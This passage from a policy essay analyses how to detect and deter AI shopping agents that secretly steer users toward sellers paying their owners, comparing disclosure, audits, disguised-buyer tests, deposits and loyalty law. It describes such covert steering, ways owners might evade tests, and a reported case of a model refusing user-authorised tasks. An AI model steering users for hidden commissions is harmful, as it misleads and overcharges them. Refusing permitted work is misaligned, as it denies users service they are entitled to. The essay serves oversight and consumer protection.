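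The form would probably change few decisions by itself. A card quoting the chatbot's instructions halved its influence in the political experiment, but sponsorship labels on books had a small and uncertain effect, and knowing who pays helped only somewhat in the two-hotel model. The form may be more useful for directing price checks and audits to the purchases where B has a reason to steer.

Owners could evade the rule, much as India's insurance agents did, by earning money in a way it doesn't cover. B's owner could replace its commission with an annual marketing contract or discounted computing power from a hotel group. The form would therefore have to cover anything of value the owner receives from a company whose sales the agent can affect.

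### Showing what the agent left out

Suppose B recommends a room at $180. A comparison tool could show that room next to the best room that meets the user's criteria at a hotel that pays B nothing. If the second room were $145, the user would see the $35 difference before paying.

The evidence for comparisons is mixed. Asking for a neutral table worked when the model had only two flights to compare, but in the large mock shop, agents needed software that fixed the criteria and checked whether the search was complete. The comparison tool would need something similar. The tool should not belong to B's owner, who could choose a poor alternative or describe a good one in a few dull words. If every hotel pays B, the tool can only show the one that pays B the least.

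Some feedback has to come after the purchase. The tool could save the prices on offer when the user books a room, report a few days later whether the same room had been available for less at the time of booking, and ask after a month whether the purchase turned out well. The comparison has to use the saved prices because a price drop the following week is not evidence that the agent was disloyal.

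People in the laboratory learned from feedback that came within minutes, so it is unclear how much users would learn from a report that arrives weeks later. Sellers could also defeat the price check by giving a product a model number that no other shop uses, or by blocking outside agents as Amazon does.

### Separate scores for competence and loyalty

A single rating doesn't show whether an agent has poor judgement or steers users to serve a hidden incentive, and laboratory participants couldn't tell the difference from wrong answers either. Separate scores for judgement and steering could help, provided that each kind of purchase has its own scores.

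In the earlier example, a user needed about 50 price checks across all purchases to tell B from A. On hotels alone, B misses a cheaper listing half the time, so about four checks are enough. A user who read the payment statement would know to check hotels first.

Each score should also show how many observations it is based on. Without the counts, an agent that offered a fair price in five out of five bookings would look better than one that did so in 480 out of 500. Under the estimation rule from the section on feedback, the first agent has an estimated fair-price rate of 86%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and the second has a rate of 96%, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

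A low score on hotels could still mean that the agent is bad at choosing hotels. Checking how many of its bad choices pay commission helps to settle this. If half of all hotels pay commission, about half of an incompetent agent's bad choices should be paying hotels, while nearly all of B's would be. If B's share were 95%, about six bad choices would give odds of 20 to 1 against innocent error. This assumes that paying hotels are otherwise similar to the rest, which an auditor would have to check.

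### Warnings when trust and the record diverge

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that warns users when they seem to trust it too much or too little. It estimates the user's trust mainly from whether they accept its output and partly from their ratings. It estimates its own trustworthiness from evidence about its performance. It warns the user when the two estimates differ by more than a set threshold.

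Ding and colleagues ran the system for 15 sessions in hiring, finance and law, recording 144 steps. When users trusted the system too much, correcting its output narrowed the gap in all six observed cases. But M depended on an observer's judgment of each event, so part of the narrowing may reflect the observer's scoring. The team also found that M started from a general benchmark rather than evidence about the task, and that higher stakes did not trigger warnings sooner, although the team had intended them to.

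The first problem would matter for B. Suppose a user follows B's advice 90% of the time, and the tool warns when the gap between that rate and B's success rate reaches 15 points. B succeeds 77% of the time overall, so the gap is 13 points and the tool gives no warning. On hotels, B succeeds 65% of the time, and the 25-point gap would trigger a warning.

The rule also ignores the user's alternatives, which is a more basic weakness. Someone who could otherwise only guess should always follow an adviser that is right 65% of the time, yet the tool would flag this as too much trust. A better warning would appear when a user keeps relying on one agent even though another has a better record on the same task.

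### An agent that vets other agents

Few people will read payment statements and compare scores before booking a room. A personal agent could do it for them, so it matters how well AI models learn whom to trust.

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) studied trust with a survival game for four agents. Each agent knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team escapes if one of them volunteers the correct combined password. An agent can pay a coin to check another's puzzle. A volunteer who gives a wrong password dies, and if nobody volunteers, the game kills an agent at random. The model under test played three of the agents, and a script with a controlled error rate played the fourth. Chen measured trust by how much less the model checked than a version of it that remembered nothing from earlier games.

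| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game after working with a reliable partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 (could be chance) |

After the scripted partner made a mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focused their checks on that partner, while the two Claude models checked the whole team more. These patterns resemble the component-specific and system-wide trust that researchers have found in people. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never stopped checking, did worst in every condition, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds when nobody volunteered.

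Constant checking did badly partly because each check cost a coin and delay was fatal. A price check costs a shopping agent almost nothing, so a vetting agent has much less reason to check less often, and doing so would also be dangerous. If a vetting agent checked every hotel booking, it would find B's first missed bargain after two bookings on average. If it cut its checks by 85%, as GPT-5.1 did with a reliable partner, it would need about 13 bookings, which would take more than a year for someone who makes ten a year.

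Spreading out the steering might help B further. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the partner that made the mistakes when two came close together, and 24% when two came further apart. The comparison used ten runs per condition. More importantly, that partner was unreliable but gained nothing from misleading anyone, so the study measures how models respond to a partner's errors, not whether they can detect disloyalty.

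A vetting agent also has an owner, so users still have to judge whether that agent is loyal to them. If B's owner paid the vetting agent's owner to have it recommend B over A, the user could not realistically detect this from how purchases turned out. The temptation to accept such payments would grow with the vetting agent's popularity. Suppose a million people each pay $20 a year for a vetting agent and spend $1,000 a year on hotels. Subscriptions would bring in $20 million, while a 5% commission on the hotel bookings would bring in $50 million.

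A vetting agent can still help, because the user has one agent to judge instead of ten, and auditors can concentrate on that one. It works best if it charges users a flat fee, sells nothing itself, and publishes the price checks behind its verdicts so that others can repeat them.

### Lasting identities and verified purchases

Scores have little value if B's owner can abandon a bad one. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal, would give every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable identifier linked to its owner's verified legal identity. B's owner would then need a new company to escape B's record, and even that would fail if the register also named the people who control each company.

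Today an agent usually logs in with its user's credentials, so a shop sees only the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues want shops and banks to be able to verify who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised. To protect users, they prefer short-lived credentials for each task to a lasting identity. Both aims can be met if the company has a lasting identity and the user's credentials expire. A lasting record of every user's purchases would be a serious privacy risk and isn't needed to judge the agent.

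Standards are still incomplete. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. The register would also need to record changes to an agent's commissions and instructions, since both can change while its name stays the same.

Requiring a receipt for each rating doesn't prevent false ratings, as Amazon's paid reviews showed. A price check attached to the receipt would be a more useful test of an agent's loyalty to the user than a star rating. It would reveal an overpayment that a satisfied customer never noticed, and a false price check would be easier to disprove than a false rating.

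### Deposits

A deposit gives an agent something to lose even if it can replace its identity. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deposit money before taking on high-stakes tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds malicious or negligent conduct, the money goes to the injured party or an insurance pool. They have not tested the scheme, and they note that the AI overseers would need protection from manipulation.

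The required deposit depends on how often someone detects the steering. The shopping agent in the section on rating systems could gain $5,000 by steering for a month and would lose $10,810 if its users found out. If they found out only 10% of the time, the agent would need a deposit of about $39,200 to make cheating unprofitable, or 39% of the value of the purchases it handles in a month.

Deposits are therefore a poor substitute for detection, and large ones make wrongful penalties expensive. If the overseer wrongly took an honest agent's $39,200 deposit in one month out of a hundred, the agent would lose an average of $392 a month, about a fifth of its $2,000 in fees. Large companies could also raise the deposit far more easily than a new competitor.

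### Disguised buyers

Repeated tests by disguised buyers are the most direct way to collect the missing observations. Suppose a testing body asks each agent for 20 hotel bookings a week, stops before paying, and looks for the same room at a lower price. Out of 20 bookings, a loyal agent misses a cheaper listing about once and B about ten times. If the test flags any agent with five or more misses, it detects B in 99.4% of weeks and wrongly flags a loyal agent in 0.26%.

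Testing 30 kinds of purchase this way takes 600 requests a week for each agent. Over a year, it would produce about four false alarms for a loyal agent, so the testers should repeat a test before publishing the result. Two false alarms in a row on the same kind of purchase would be very rare, while B would fail both tests nearly 99% of the time.

Such tests have worked on models whose instructions the researchers wrote themselves, but the owner of a deployed product might detect the test. The testing body could instead use records from volunteers with long histories, but people who volunteer for price checks are probably the ones B's owner would leave alone. A regulator with access to the agent's instructions could find some of what these methods miss.

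### A legal duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would make disloyalty unlawful, whereas the other designs help users find loyal agents. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) points out that fiduciary duties and accountability let people trust human agents they can't watch closely. The law doesn't yet provide the same support for AI agents.

Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to extend the duty on their own, because software can't be an agent in the legal sense and users don't control its developer closely enough. They ask Congress to place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting with finance and healthcare. Those companies would have to disclose commercial ties and avoid steering that materially harms the user. They would also need informed consent for other uses of the user's data, and approval before certain high-stakes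 actions.

According to the brief, private lawsuits probably wouldn't be enough, since users can't see the steering and each loses little. Each of B's hotel customers overpays by about $350 a year, which is rarely worth a lawsuit. If B has 100,000 such customers, the total is $35 million, which would give a regulator good reason to act.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that an agent should put the user's benefit first unless that would break the law, and that a developer who imposes its own idea of harmlessness can breach this duty. Under a duty of loyalty this broad, an agent that refused a lawful but dangerous purchase might count as disloyal. A duty limited to commercial conflicts of interest would avoid most disputes over such refusals and still cover B.

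### The law in the United States, the European Union and Britain

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its endorsement guidelines call for disclosure of ties that might affect a recommendation's credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the FTC's AI cases have so far concerned exaggerated marketing. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), the FTC proposed in July to treat it as potentially deceptive when companies quietly steer a model's output towards goals users don't expect. The proposal targets state AI regulation, but its reasoning also seems to apply to a hidden commission.

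The most relevant bill is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July. It is before the Senate Commerce Committee (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The bill would let people send their own agents to platforms with more than 50 million American customers. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, published by Tech Policy Press, explains that an Amazon customer could use an outside agent, and that if she chose Alexa, Amazon would have to make sure Alexa served her interests. Outside agents could then make the price comparisons that Amazon's block now prevents.

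The U.S. Senate's June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would forbid an agent to act in ways that benefit itself at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm or go against the user's reasonable expectations. Agents would have to keep records that users can request, and could hand a task to another company's agent only if the user specifically agrees and the second agent owes the same duties. When setting fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

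The draft has some gaps that B's owner might exploit:

- It covers agents that users authorise to act on a large platform, so a chatbot that recommends a hotel and leaves the booking to the user might fall outside it.
- The rule on self-interest mentions benefits to the agent, while commissions go to its owner. The rules on harm and expectations might still cover them, but naming the owner would be safer.
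- Owners may be able to register by vouching for themselves, with a review up to 180 days later.
- Certified agents are presumed to comply unless someone shows otherwise. A certifier can't earn most of its revenue from a single agent company, but it could earn all of it from three. The TRUSTe seal showed how badly that can work when the certifier is lenient.

The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices covers misleading omissions before, during and after a sale, so it may already apply to a hidden commission. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would add nearly twenty specific duties, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), but Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions. *Assessing the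 EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people who use AI agents.

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 forbids traders from leaving out information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision. The competition authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. A hidden commission could break this rule, but the Act doesn't impose a general duty to put the user first.

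### Loyalty by contract

A company could also promise loyalty in its terms of service. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes a project in which Stanford University and Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, are working on this. Consumer Reports' *CR Innovation Initiative* includes plans for prototype agents and benchmarks for loyalty. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa sent people to one of the project's workshops, according to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*. Their involvement may make the standards easier to adopt, but companies shouldn't control what a benchmark measures if it will be used to judge them.

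In *Loyal Agent Evals*, written for the Stanford project, Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April. None expressly accepted a duty of loyalty, and all left users with much of the risk of relying on the answers. Companies that sell software to law firms often accept limited duties of this kind because the firms need their confidential material protected. The consumer companies could therefore choose to do the same.

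Greenwood also gave GPT-4o mini a contract listing its duties and tested it on 47 scenarios. Another model judged that GPT-4o mini had behaved properly in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. The main failure was refusing tasks that the user had authorised. Only three scenarios tested a conflict of interest, and GPT-4o mini passed all of them, but three passes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. The test also covered only one old model, which had been given its duties in writing, and B's owner is unlikely to supply such a contract voluntarily.

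### Free service and the cost of loyalty

Many people knowingly accept advertising in return for a free service, and a strict duty of loyalty could take that choice away. The draft AI AGENT Act bars agents from using customers' data for advertising, even with their consent. Davis Wright Tremaine expect such duties to push companies towards subscriptions and flat fees. People who can't afford a subscription might then lose a useful assistant. Genasci Smith and colleagues would let data be used for advertising with informed consent. That approach fits better with a free service whose labelled advertisements don't affect the answers.

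The revenue that funds free agents also gives companies a reason to steer users. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, quote Walmart's chief executive telling investors that shoppers who used the company's assistant spent roughly 35% more than those who didn't. That difference explains why a retailer might offer an assistant for free, but it isn't evidence of steering, because people planning a large shop may be more likely to use the assistant.

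Testing, registration and secure records also cost money, and large companies can spread these costs over more customers. Registration and certification could therefore hinder small competitors, although the platform-access rules in Warner's bill would help them. Fees proportional to an agent's sales would reduce the disadvantage, and a public testing body could publish scores for small companies' agents without charging the companies.

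### A combined design for agents A, B and C

Suppose all three owners register under their companies' names and file payment statements. A testing body sends 20 disguised hotel requests a week to each agent, and volunteers share receipts and later report how their purchases turned out. B steers only on hotels, which make up a fifth of purchases. After five weeks of tests, the scores might look like this (the ranges are 95% margins):

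| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sellers that pay the agent | none | some hotels | none |
| Purchases other than hotels that turned out well (400 reports) | 80% ± 4 | 80% ± 4 | 70% ± 4 |
| Hotel bookings that turned out well (100 reports) | 80% ± 8 | 65% ± 9 | 70% ± 9 |
| Hotel tests that found the same room for less (100 tests) | 5% ± 4 | 50% ± 10 | 5% ± 4 |

Outcomes alone can't separate B from C on hotels, because the margins overlap. The price tests separate them easily.

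If a good purchase is worth $100 to the user and each steered booking costs $35 too much, A is worth $80 per purchase. B is worth $30 on hotels and $80 on everything else, for an average of $70. C is worth $70 on every purchase. A user who knows only these averages would be indifferent between B and C. With scores for each task, the user could book hotels through C and buy everything else through B, for an average of $78.

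That is only $2 less per purchase than A provides, or $104 a year for someone who makes one purchase a week. If A charges $10 a month ($120 a year) and B and C are free, using B and C together is the better deal. Users can therefore benefit from an agent that takes commissions, as long as they know where not to use it.

B's owner would lose its hotel business and might stop steering. It might instead sign a commission agreement with airlines. It should then update the payment statement at once, and the weekly tests should catch any failure to do so. Steering would be hardest to detect if it targeted only users who never compare prices or share their receipts. Penalties could deter this only if a regulator could inspect the agent's instructions and records.

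| Part of the design | What researchers have tested | What is still inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company identity | A lasting public record for American financial advisers, with mixed results | That it would deter owners of AI agents |
| Payment statement | Labels and a card showing a chatbot's instructions | That shoppers would use a list of payments by task |
| Disguised buyers | Controlled tests of models, and visits to human advisers | That testers could stay disguised from a deployed agent |
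| Scores by task | Learning from quick, clear feedback in laboratories | All the scores above, and that users would divide their purchases between agents |
| Receipts and delayed reports | Ratings from verified buyers, which sellers managed to corrupt | That automatic price checks would be harder to corrupt |
| Deposit and duty of loyalty | Better advice from human advisers who owe a duty to clients | The size of the deposit, and any effect on AI agents |
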